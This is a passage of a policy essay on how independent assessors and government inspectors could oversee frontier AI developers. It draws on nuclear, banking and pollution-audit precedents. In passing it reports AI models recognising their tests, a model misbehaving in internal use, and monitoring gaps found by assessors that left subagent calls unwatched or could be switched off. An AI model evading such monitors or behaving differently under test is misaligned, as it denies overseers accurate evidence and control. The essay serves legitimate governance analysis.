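The GAO's criticism is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The NRC had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant, so it borrowed guidance meant for changes to a plant's licence. It did not always follow that guidance and mostly did not record how it was applied. The NRC's risk estimate was too low, yet still exceeded the level the agency normally accepts. The NRC (2004) complained that a draft of the GAO report was not balanced, and it rejected the recommendation to write specific guidance on shutdowns.

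According to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, an internal team investigating the agency's own mistakes made 51 recommendations within seven months of the discovery, and managers accepted nearly all of them. But the NRC had hesitated for months when cracks were only probable, and then acted within a week once it knew about the hole. An AI regulator would usually have to decide while a problem is only probable, because a model's tendency to deceive is much harder to see than a hole in steel.

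### Thirty-one open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. It had invested their deposits in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. When the bank failed, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 open findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks.

In *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (April 2023), Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wrote that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become by tripling its assets between 2019 and 2021. He also found that when they did see problems, they didn't make the bank fix them fast enough.

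In November 2021 supervisors issued six findings about whether the bank could raise cash in a crisis. In May 2022 they issued three more about its board, risk management and internal audit. That August they rated its governance deficient and began preparing a memorandum of understanding, an agreement that would commit the bank to specific changes. The bank failed seven months later, before the memorandum was finished.

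The number of findings was also a poor guide to which problems mattered. In their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, supervisors noted weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no finding about it until November 2022. Meanwhile the bank had broken its own limit on that risk, and in April 2022 it responded by changing its model's assumptions, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it.

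Supervisors told Barr's team that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks, to meet a higher standard of proof and to show that they gave banks due process. Barr blamed a change in policy under his predecessor, Randal Quarles, who disputed this. No written rule required supervisors to hold back, so it's hard to know how much the change contributed. The slow procedure is better documented, and the Federal Reserve already had the legal power to act faster.

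### Political override

Politicians can also intervene with a regulator on a firm's behalf. In April 1987 five US senators met federal regulators about Lincoln Savings, a California thrift whose owner, Charles Keating, had raised money for them. A few weeks later, the San Francisco office that supervised Lincoln recommended seizing it. The national board instead took the case away from that office, and Lincoln stayed open until April 1989. Its failure cost taxpayers more than $2 billion.

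The board's chairman denied that the senators had influenced him, and nobody proved that they had. But the San Francisco examiners were right two years early, and moving the case made it easy to ignore them. A government could ignore AI inspectors in the same way, by transferring a disputed company to a friendlier office.

### What a contract lets an assessor do

An embedded assessor whose concerns go unanswered can publish what the contract allows or leave, but can't stop a training run. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that in February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released the model anyway, explaining that Apollo had seen many signs that the model recognised its tests, so a useful assessment would have needed much more work. By contrast, a listed company would be in serious trouble if its auditor refused to give an opinion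 on its accounts.

Assessors have had more success getting easy repairs made. METR found a bug at Anthropic that left some calls to subagents, the helpers that an AI agent starts, unmonitored. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. They add that METR's public report describes no formal route METR could have taken if Anthropic had refused.

Publication is the main pressure an assessor can apply, so the terms on redaction matter a lot.

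| Arrangement | What the public gets | What the company may remove | Can the assessor say what is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues' recommendation | A detailed report at least every quarter | Narrow categories of sensitive information | Yes, and must say whether it affects the conclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Two reports from a four-month pilot | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | It can explain how the removals affect its conclusions |
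| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | A detailed report | Any non-public information beyond an agreed description of scope and terms | The report explains how much the redactions matter |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | A broad summary | Sensitive information | No |
| METR's risk report on four companies | One public report | Non-public information the company has not approved | Not for every omission |

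Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are a clear improvement on those for the monitoring review. OpenAI may still ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, and readers would then have to trust Apollo's judgement. That is acceptable for a real trade secret, but less acceptable if it happens to most of the serious findings. Apollo should at least publish how many pieces of evidence it removed and which conclusions they supported.

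Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed similar limits. According to Charnock and colleagues, he would let a company remove information that is commercially or security-sensitive, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else, but would not let it remove findings because they are unfavourable. A company preparing a launch could describe a lot of information as commercially sensitive, so someone independent should settle disputes about what qualifies.

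Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block a report as long as the public learned that the review took place, why and when. They accept that this might persuade hesitant companies to take part, but they want future agreements to guarantee publication. METR's risk report had even weaker protection, because any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public hearing about it. The disclosure terms that Mowshowitz quotes for Apollo include no exit clause.

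OpenAI also lists "responsible disclosure periods" among its protocols for the pilots, in line with its earlier request for time to fix problems before publication. Publishing a way around a monitor before anyone has fixed the flaw would be reckless. But the delay should have a time limit, or a company could keep a finding private by never finishing the repair.

Charnock and colleagues also want the company to respond publicly to each report. The company would say which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out, and why it rejects the others. A named senior employee would be formally accountable for the response. If that employee and then the board failed to resolve a serious concern, the assessor could eventually send a largely unredacted report to a government body.

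This is a good design, but it leaves open which findings should trigger escalation. Contract negotiators will be tempted to write "serious" and argue about its meaning later. A trigger that needs no judgement would be a safer addition, such as any finding the company leaves unanswered for a set number of days. The assessor must also be able to check the repair. CNA reported that METR found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including two settings that could switch it off for new agents. METR has not checked the repairs.

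### Would a board or a government stop a model?

Charnock and colleagues give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as examples of bodies that could hear unresolved concerns. Since 2024, OpenAI's committee has had the authority to delay a model's launch. That authority helps less when the company already uses the model internally.

Directors may also hesitate to use the power they have. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The dispute was not about an inspector's finding, but later directors know what happened when their predecessors challenged management.

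Companies sometimes restrict their own models. OpenAI, for example, paused access to its long-running model after it misbehaved in internal use. If a model hasn't yet misbehaved, a board would find it harder to stop it on an assessor's judgment that it will probably cause harm, especially if stopping it would put the company behind a competitor.

Apollo Research recounts that in September 2026 leaders of frontier AI companies called for "pacing the frontier", with embedded evaluators as the first step. This suggests that they take the danger seriously, but also that they would rather slow down together, which makes it less likely that one of them would stop alone over a disputed report.

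The US government has so far relied on the companies too. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and its 2026 Accord with the developers is voluntary.

Other authorities can act, though mostly later. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the industry, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, in his suit against OpenAI, counts 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, all of which happened before he sued. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market, but that power is of little use against a model that a developer has so far used only inside its American offices.

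A government in a race might also overrule its inspectors because it feared a delay. The NRC's inspector general thought its staff had given too much weight to the cost of closing one power station for some weeks. Officials who believed that a pause would give China the lead would face much greater pressure. They might be right in a particular case, so they should have to explain the decision to someone who can challenge it.

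### A finding on day 1

A report may have little effect if the deadlines for responding to it are too late. In a hypothetical case, an assessor reports on day 1 that the developer's monitors miss a kind of sabotage by AI agents. The company has 30 days to reply, and its board then has 60 days to review the reply. The model that will run those agents enters internal use on day 20, before either deadline.

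The reply arrives on day 31, when the model has been in use for 11 days. The board decides on day 91. By then the model has been in use for 71 days with a monitor that the assessor said was faulty, even though everyone met their deadline.

Suppose the finding is correct and each day of use carries a chance *h* of a serious incident. Over *d* days the chance of at least one is:

P(incident) = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*d*

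The table below uses a daily chance of 1% and assumes that a decision to fix the monitor takes effect immediately.

| Procedure | Decision | Days of use before the decision | Chance of an incident by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days for the reply, then 60 for the board | Day 91 | 71 | 51% |
| The reply and the board review both start on day 1 | Day 61 | 41 | 34% |
| 5 days for the reply, then 10 for the board | Day 16 | 0 | 0% |
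| 30 days, then 60, but the model waits | Day 91 | 0 | 0%, at a cost of 71 days' delay |

Delay can cause problems even without an incident. By day 91 the model may have written a lot of the company's code and helped to train its successor. Even if the board stopped the model that day, someone would still have to check everything it had produced.

Making the model wait is costly too, because the assessor may be wrong. If *p* is the chance that the finding is correct, *H* the cost of an incident and *c* the cost of a day's delay, waiting one more day is worthwhile when:

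*p* × *h* × *H* > *c*

With *p* at 50%, *h* at 1% and *c* at $10 million, the model should wait if an incident would cost more than $2 billion. But if the company expects to pay only a tenth of the damage, it will want to wait only if the total damage would exceed $20 billion. If the damage would fall between those two figures, a board that looks after the company's finances will let the model run even though the public would be better off if it waited. This is the best argument for letting someone outside the company make the decision.

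### Which remedies would work

Deadlines help most when something happens automatically after a company misses one. US banking law has worked this way since 1991 for banks that run short of capital. The regulator normally has 90 days to close a bank in the worst capital category or justify another course. The rule did not help at Silicon Valley Bank, whose official capital ratios looked healthy almost until it failed.

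AI has no equivalent of a bank's capital ratio, so a missed deadline is a more practical trigger for restrictions than a measured level of danger. If a developer did not answer a serious finding within five days, the developer could not put the affected model into internal use or give it new permissions until it had answered. A contract could include that rule now. The assessor would also need the right to reject an inadequate answer, because the developer could otherwise meet every deadline with a vague plan.

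Contracted assessors could publish their findings by default. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes it, even if it hasn't been fixed. AI assessors could withhold the technical details for longer but still announce at the deadline that a serious problem remains unfixed.

Making managers give written reasons for overruling an inspector helps expose softened findings, but it may do less to force action. Meserve defended the Davis-Besse decision at length, so NRC officials would probably have signed a statement of reasons and let the reactor run anyway. A written reason is mainly useful if someone else reads it in time to reverse the decision.

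Some inspectors can already stop work themselves. An inspector from Britain's Health and Safety Executive who sees a risk of serious injury can ban an activity immediately. The firm can appeal to a tribunal, but the ban stays in force unless the tribunal suspends it. US mine inspectors can order miners out of a dangerous area. They issued 48 of these withdrawal orders in 2009 at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, where an explosion killed 29 people the following April. Each order dealt with a particular hazard, and the mine's owner then carried on much as before.

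An AI regulator should have a similar temporary power, which several proposals for public oversight would allow. The order should be signed by a senior official away from the site rather than by the resident inspector, partly to protect the resident's relationship with the company's staff. It could last 14 days and cover one training run or one use of a model, and a court would hold a hearing before it expired. Judges would need independent technical advisers, since a company's lawyers could easily overwhelm a court with detail in two weeks.

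Stopping a training run by mistake would do less damage than it might seem. The company could usually resume from its latest checkpoint and use many of the idle chips for other work in the meantime. It would lose some time and money but not months of training. Stopping a model that customers depend on would do more damage, so it should require stronger evidence.

The remaining remedy is to notify a second authority automatically, which makes it harder for one agency to bury a finding. However, Silicon Valley Bank had two supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the state of California, and neither acted in time. The second authority needs its own duty to respond, because otherwise each agency could assume that the other is dealing with the problem. Preferably, it should also have no responsibility for promoting the AI industry.

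SB 53 already requires large developers to report to California on catastrophic risks from internal use, by default every quarter. As a small first step, the state could amend the law to make them attach the assessor's list of unresolved findings. The state would then have an account that the company did not write, months before any law on stop powers passed.

Of these remedies, a temporary stop power would make the most difference, followed by deadlines with default consequences. The stop power needs legislation and officials willing to use it. Until then, developers and assessors should write short deadlines into their contracts, with a default hold on the affected model if a deadline is missed. If a company refused even a five-day hold on a model not yet in use, the public would have some reason to doubt that it meant to take the assessor's findings seriously.

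### How often to expect inaction

Developers will probably continue to fix faults quickly when the fix is easy, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. They are much more likely to delay when the fix would hold up an important model. If the procedures stay as slow as in the timed example, developers will almost certainly use some models internally while serious findings about them are unresolved.

There is perhaps a 70% chance that, within five years, an AI incident will harm people or organisations outside the developer because of a weakness that an inspector or assessor had already reported in writing. No such case is publicly known yet. The estimate is based on how often such cases occurred in older industries and how little power today's assessors have to make a company respond.

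If governments gain the power to stop a model, some of the failures to act will be by regulators rather than companies. Within ten years of getting that power, a regulator is more likely than not to receive a written warning from its own technical staff and let the model run anyway. Officials will find this easiest to justify when the evidence is uncertain and a rival seems close behind, which may be the case for most of the warnings they receive.

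## Secrecy, model theft and misuse by governments

Any inspector who can read a developer's training code might leak it, and a government might use its inspectors for purposes other than safety. Developers therefore have good reasons to refuse some requests for access, but they can also use those reasons as an excuse to refuse requests that would merely embarrass them.

### Telling a security reason from an excuse

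In 1948 a US Air Force B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, killing nine men. The widows of three civilian engineers who died sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the report would expose military secrets, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted that claim in *United States v. Reynolds* without reading the report. When the report became public about half a century later, it described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment. A later court declined to call the original claim a fraud, so the Air Force may have been overcautious rather than dishonest. A judge could have checked the claim quickly by reading the report in private.

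When an AI developer refuses an inspector access, the inspector can start by asking whether it also refuses its own employees who do the same task. If the company's safety staff may read a file, an inspector with the same vetting and the same kind of laptop adds little risk. OpenAI refused to let METR and Redwood query the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. It says it had closed the model to its own researchers too, and if so, the refusal passes this test. But a company can also pass by refusing everyone, so if nobody independent of a project may examine it, the inspector should report that as a finding.

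When a company refuses an inspector access to something, it should state in writing what it is protecting, who could misuse it and when the refusal expires. After a year the inspector can compare the refusals. If most of the company's trade secrecy claims were for files about failed tests, it was probably hiding something.

A vetted third person who works for neither side should then be able to read the withheld material and review the refusal. A source in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that what the labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Reward settings, for example, may give a company its lead over competitors and also teach its model to deceive. The company then has a genuine reason to withhold the settings and the inspector has an equally genuine need to see them, so the reviewer has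 to find a safe way to show them to the inspector.

A refusal that fails one of these tests may still be honest, for instance if the company has no written procedure yet. If a refusal fails all three, the inspector should treat it as concealment and publicly report the refusal.

### What an inspector could leak

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes model weights and training infrastructure as valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states. Even if the inspector is honest, an attacker could steal their password or infect their laptop. Charnock and colleagues point out that stolen credentials are one of the most common ways into an organisation, and that leaked keys can stay valid for months.

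Model weights are easier to protect because they are so large. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes. If an inspector's account can send out only 100 megabytes a day, which is plenty for notes and test results, copying that model would take about 55 years. An attacker might find a way around the limit, but would probably have more success targeting an employee whose job involves moving weights.

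How much inspectors add to the risk depends on how many people already have access. Suppose that an attacker has a 0.1% chance each year of taking over any given account, independently of the others. With *n* accounts, the chance of getting at least one is:

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.999^*n*

Six inspectors raise the chance from 86.5% to 86.6% for a system open to 2,000 employees, and from 2.0% to 2.6% for a project open to only 20 people. These numbers are invented, but a developer has a better case for limiting inspectors on a closely held project than on a system most of its engineers use. It could admit one inspector to the small project instead of six. An account with access to every project in the company would be riskier than the formula suggests, because attackers would try harder to get it.

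Research secrets are harder to protect, because a valuable training method may fit into one sentence that an inspector can remember. According to Reuters, the companies fear that evaluators will take this knowledge to rivals. Measures under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

Developers already face a larger version of this risk from their own employees. California does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor, so an engineer who designed a training method can leave and start work at a rival the following week. Charnock and colleagues note that an assessor bound by a strict cooling-off period could in some respects be safer than an employee.

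Rules for individuals don't cover the sale of an assessor organisation. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. A developer that bought an assessor might also acquire the secrets of rivals the assessor had inspected. Contracts should require the assessor to return or destroy confidential material before any such sale, although its staff would still remember some of it.

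Barring people from working at two labs at once makes the shortage of skill harder to fix, because having specialists move between developers is one of the better ways to relieve it. The rule makes sense for people who study training methods, but much less for those who test monitors and agent permissions, since the public benefits when a good way of monitoring agents spreads.

Information can also get out through the courts. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that fears lawsuits may press an assessor to keep few notes, but then nobody can check whether the published report matches what the assessor found. A neutral custodian could hold the notes to prevent casual leaks, though a court might still order their release.

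### Projects the inspector has never heard of

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was working towards a bomb, partly in buildings on the same site that the inspectors did not routinely visit.

AI developers also compartmentalize their work so that staff know only about their own project, usually to protect it from spies and competitors. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI employees working on a model code-named Strawberry had to check that colleagues belonged to the same "tent" before discussing it in shared offices. An inspector who questions only staff outside a project may get honest answers from people who don't know it exists. Giving the inspector the same access as a comparable employee doesn't solve this, because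 that employee may not know either.

An inspector with a complete register of projects would know that each one exists and could ask to see it. If the company refused, the inspector could apply the tests for a security excuse, which is impossible for a project the inspector doesn't know about. Each entry would need only a number, a responsible manager, the models and computing power in use, the systems that the project's agents can reach, and the number of people with clearance.

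A company could leave a project off the register, but comparing the register with computing time can reveal the omission, just as it can reveal missing agent records. A cluster of 100,000 chips provides 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If registered projects, idle time and repairs account for 66 million, the missing 6 million are equivalent to running about 8,300 chips for the whole month. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a similar check on whole countries, comparing declared computing with chip makers' production and sales records, satellite images and electricity use.

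This check would find a large hidden training run but could easily miss a small dangerous project. Retraining a model to ignore its safeguards takes comparatively few chips, and giving an agent a password with broad access takes none. A manager might also describe a project misleadingly. Inspectors should therefore visit a few of the listed projects at random each quarter, including some that look routine.

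The register would itself be worth stealing. To limit the risk of theft, its entries could carry numbers instead of descriptive names, and a senior inspector could read them on a single machine in the company's building.

### Three ways to show secret material

After the discoveries in Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency's member states agreed the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives the Agency's inspectors access to more places in countries that accept it. The inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, and less for some visits to a site they are already inspecting. Under the protocol's provisions for managed access, they say where they want to go and what they need to establish. The state may then cover equipment or keep them to an agreed route, for instance, to protect commercial secrets or information useful to a bomb maker. But its restrictions must not prevent the Agency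 from obtaining credible assurance that the site contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

Managed access suits model weights because the inspector can test a model without holding a copy of them. The inspector chooses a checkpoint and writes a test, a company engineer runs it, and both watch the model's answers. To stop the company from substituting a better-behaved model, the engineer computes the checkpoint's cryptographic fingerprint in front of the inspector, who compares it with the one recorded when the company saved the checkpoint. Charnock and colleagues suggest that early pilots could start similarly, with developers running the evaluators' tests, and later move to more direct inspection.

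The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, sets the scope, timetable and resources of an on-site inspection in advance. The inspected bank then provides a lockable office with a workstation for each inspector and read-only access to the relevant systems. Team members from outside the central bank sign individual confidentiality agreements.

Read-only access works best for logs, because inspectors mainly need to search them and nobody can accuse the inspectors of altering the evidence. But read-only access is not enough for testing a monitor. For example, the attribution flaw METR found at Anthropic depended on a single software setting. Someone reading the code might have suspected the flaw, but confirming it required changing the setting. Inspectors therefore also need a test copy of the monitoring system that they are free to break.

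In patent cases, a company may have to show its source code to a competitor's lawyers and experts. The model order used by the federal court for northern California lets them read it on a secured computer with no internet connection, usually at the office of the owner's lawyers. They can request limited printouts but can't copy the files, and they must keep a record of everyone who has inspected the code. The owner may watch them, but only to prevent copying. If the two sides disagree about whether something deserves protection, a judge decides, and the side that wants secrecy must justify it.

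This is a good model for training code, which an inspector may have to read at length but rarely needs to take away. The limit on watching is also worth copying, because a company that can see every file the inspector opens may guess what an employee has told the inspector. The activity logs that Charnock and colleagues recommend for detecting misuse would create the same problem if the company could read them freely. An independent security firm could hold the logs and open them only when it suspected a leak.

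Each arrangement can also be adapted to the other kinds of material:

| Material | Managed access | Secured room with read-only access | Source-code review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The inspector picks a checkpoint and the company runs the test | The inspector reads storage records and fingerprints, but not the weights | Little use, because people learn almost nothing by reading weights |
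| Training code | The company shows the parts that bear on an agreed question | The inspector searches the current code | The inspector searches a fixed copy on an offline computer |
| Logs | The inspector picks the dates and the company masks customers' data | The inspector searches the live records | The inspector searches an offline copy, which soon goes out of date |

### When the findings are secret too

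US bank examiners' reports and ratings are also secret. They belong to the regulator, the bank may not publish them, and the law exempts them from freedom-of-information requests. Regulators argue that news of a bad rating could start a run, and that banks speak more openly in private. But this secrecy keeps the public from judging the examiners. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed, outsiders could not ask why its supervisors had left 31 findings open, because they didn't know the findings existed.

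Fear of a bank-style run is a weak reason for secrecy in AI, since a chatbot's users don't lose their savings if they are slow to leave. A better reason is that publishing a flaw helps attackers, but that mostly stops applying once the company fixes the flaw. AI companies also have a worse reason to want secrecy, which is that an unfavourable report could cost them a lot of money. Reuters notes that they are seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible stock-market listings.

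A contract seen by Reuters bars an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. This trial period is understandable, but the contract should specify when it ends.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a better example to follow than the bank regulators. It publishes its reports on plant safety. For inspections of physical security, it withholds the details but generally discloses whether inspectors found problems and whether any went beyond the lowest grade of significance. AI inspectors could divide their own information in a similar way:

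| When to publish | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Every quarter | Who inspected and for how long; requests made and refused, with the type of reason; the share of registered projects examined; the number of serious findings still open and the age of the oldest |
| After repair, or at a fixed deadline | A general description of each weakness and of any near miss |
| Never | Weights, training code, customers' data, and the names of employees who spoke in confidence |

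The list needs to include near misses explicitly. Charnock and colleagues warn that there may be pressure to omit an incident that caused no harm, even if it exposed an important weakness.

Suppose inspectors announce that they made 120 requests in a quarter and the company refused 12, nine of them for security reasons. They add that an outside reviewer overturned six of those nine refusals. The announcement gives away no technical secrets, but readers can see that the company overuses security as a reason to refuse requests. If only three requests had been made all quarter, readers could question whether the inspectors were doing their job.

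### When a government wants more than safety

After the Gulf War the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its inspectors. Iraq hid weapons programmes from them for years and accused them of spying. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspectors' work as cover to listen to Iraqi military communications, including some unrelated to banned weapons. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied allowing this. According to The Washington Post, American agents had hidden part of the operation from UNSCOM.

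The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and UN weapons inspectors did not return until November 2002. Iraq had obstructed inspections long before the spying was reported, so the spying was not the main reason for their absence, but it gave Iraq a good argument for keeping them out. UNSCOM's successor employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted information from intelligence agencies but refused to supply any in return.

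An AI inspector would see things that intelligence agencies want, such as what foreign customers ask a model to do, or software flaws that a model has found and nobody has fixed. The US government already uses frontier models for its own operations. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites reports that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to help with offensive cyber operations. An agency that uses a model to attack other countries' computers may not want an inspector to tell software makers which flaws to fix.

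Anthropic's dealings with the US government in 2026 also illustrate the danger of political pressure. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes friction early in the year over Anthropic's bans on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. In June, according to CFR, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, citing unspecified national security concerns.

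Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with government restrictions. Officials later made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, which they thought had similar capabilities. This is some evidence that officials were not simply punishing Anthropic. But Fortune describes the restrictions as having few rules and little transparency, so outsiders can't judge whether officials treated the two companies alike.

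These disputes did not involve resident inspectors. If inspectors had been present, officials could have cited only the findings that supported a decision they had already made. Anthropic's staff would also have had reason to wonder whether an inspector was asking questions on behalf of a safety agency or a department the company was fighting in court.

An official could also favour one company by giving it a rival's training method or by delaying the rival's launch over a flaw that every developer has. Such leaks are hard to trace. Selective delay is easier to detect if the regulator examines the same issue at every developer and publishes how long it delayed each launch.

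A law that creates AI inspectors should therefore limit what they can pass on. They could share company information with other agencies only to prevent a serious danger or prosecute a serious crime, and would have to record each disclosure for a court or congressional committee to review. Their agency should employ them directly and accept nobody on loan from an intelligence service. Blix's rule of accepting intelligence without giving any back would also suit AI inspectors, because intelligence agencies may know which foreign groups are trying to steal weights. Even with these limits, it is more likely than not that over ten years of resident inspection someone will credibly accuse the government of using inspectors for intelligence or political ends.

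### Inspectors from a rival state

Spying is a much greater concern when a rival government sends the inspectors, as it would under Whole-Lab Inspection. The inspectors would have read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. AI Frontiers argues that this access would not change much, because AI companies' secrets are already easy for states to steal. Employees change jobs and discuss breakthroughs on the company's Slack, insiders can be bribed or coerced, and hackers have many ways in.

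An inspector could probably learn more than a spy. A spy may get only some of the secrets, months late, and have to guess which ones matter. An inspector could read the research as employees wrote it and ask them to explain it. As developers get better at protecting their secrets, spies will also be able to steal less, so giving an inspector access would add more to the risk.

AI Frontiers points out that Russian and American inspectors counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. Those inspectors mainly needed a number, so the host could cover the warheads to hide their design. An agreement to limit how many chips each country uses for training could work similarly. A ban on using AI to design better AI would be much harder to check without exposing secrets, because inspectors would have to understand the research. A first agreement between rivals should therefore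 limit things that inspectors can count, even if that slows AI development less precisely.

### A remit that keeps growing

Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, warns that a supervisor's remit may expand, placing more burden on companies and drawing attention away from the most serious risks. He also worries that officials could use their discretion arbitrarily. The two problems reinforce each other, because a wider remit gives officials more grounds to pressure a company.

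Something similar happened in banking. Examiners used to criticise banks for "reputation risk", the danger that bad publicity would hurt the bank. Some lawful but unpopular businesses, including payday lenders and cryptocurrency firms, complained that examiners used this to push banks into dropping them. People disagree about how often this happened, but in 2025 the federal bank regulators moved to stop examining banks for reputation risk.

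Politicians may want inspectors at AI companies to look into political bias. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. An inspector with access to training data and reward settings could help enforce such a standard on every version of a model, including those the government never buys. Another administration could use the same access to push models in the opposite direction.

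In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills says supervision should be used only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. Legislators could apply the same three conditions to each new task proposed for the inspectors.

Political bias would fail the first condition, because anyone can study it by questioning a released model. Most copyright disputes would fail it too, since courts can order a company to disclose its training data. Protecting model weights would probably pass all three, because outsiders can't examine the protection properly and a theft could be very dangerous. If a task passes, the legislature should add it by a public vote, with more staff and a date on which it expires unless renewed.

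## Who appoints, pays and rotates the inspectors

Before an inspector starts on site, someone has to choose the inspector, fund the post, set its length and decide whether anyone will check the work. These choices affect all four steps, and they often conflict. For example, moving inspectors frequently makes it harder for a company to win them over, but they also know the company less well.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

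The best evidence on appointment and payment comes from another experiment in Gujarat, the Indian state where economists also tested extra inspections. From 1996 its more polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year, who measured their emissions in three seasons and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees.

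Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a sample of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half of them, they changed the system for two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
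- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeats earned up to 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

At the plants that kept the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Misreporting was especially bad for particles from boiler chimneys, where auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit but repeat measurements showed 59%. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

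The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The drop was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme polluters, which probably explains why they responded most. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at about one plant in ten.

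Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the experiment. Because the experiment combined all four changes, nobody can say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the pay helped, but the economists had not randomised its timing.

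### What carries over to AI

The finding about who hires the auditor should also apply to AI, since developers choose their assessors much as the plants chose their auditors. METR has admitted that its need for good relationships partly shaped what it published. That is a much milder effect of the same dependence than inventing results, which nobody has accused an AI assessor of doing.

Random assignment is harder to copy because Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while AI has a handful of qualified assessors, some of whom do only one kind of work. An independent body could still pick at random when two or three organisations were suitable, and appoint the only suitable one otherwise. Either way, the developer could no longer choose a lenient assessor or dismiss a strict one.

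Repeat measurements work well for checking chimney readings because a second team can use the same instrument. But two competent assessors could disagree in good faith about whether a model is deceptive, so a different answer would not show that the first assessor was biased. A second team could still check factual claims, such as the share of agent activity that a company monitors or whether a repair works. The company would have to keep an unaltered copy of the relevant records, because its systems might change before the second team arrived.

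Paying assessors for accuracy has the same limit. Assessors could be rewarded when a second team confirms their counts, but a bonus for each serious finding would encourage false alarms. The plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because an honest report could bring a penalty, whereas AI developers currently have less to fear from such a report.

### Two examiners, two grades

Public officials also judge differently depending on who employs them. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) studied US banks with state charters, which federal and state examiners took turns inspecting every 12 or 18 months. Because the law fixed the rotation in advance, a bank in trouble could not choose the gentler examiner. Both examiners used the same scale, from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious danger).

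Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%. State examiners also raised grades more often, partly undoing the federal downgrades. The difference was largest in the grade for management, where examiners have the most discretion. After a federal examination, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital.

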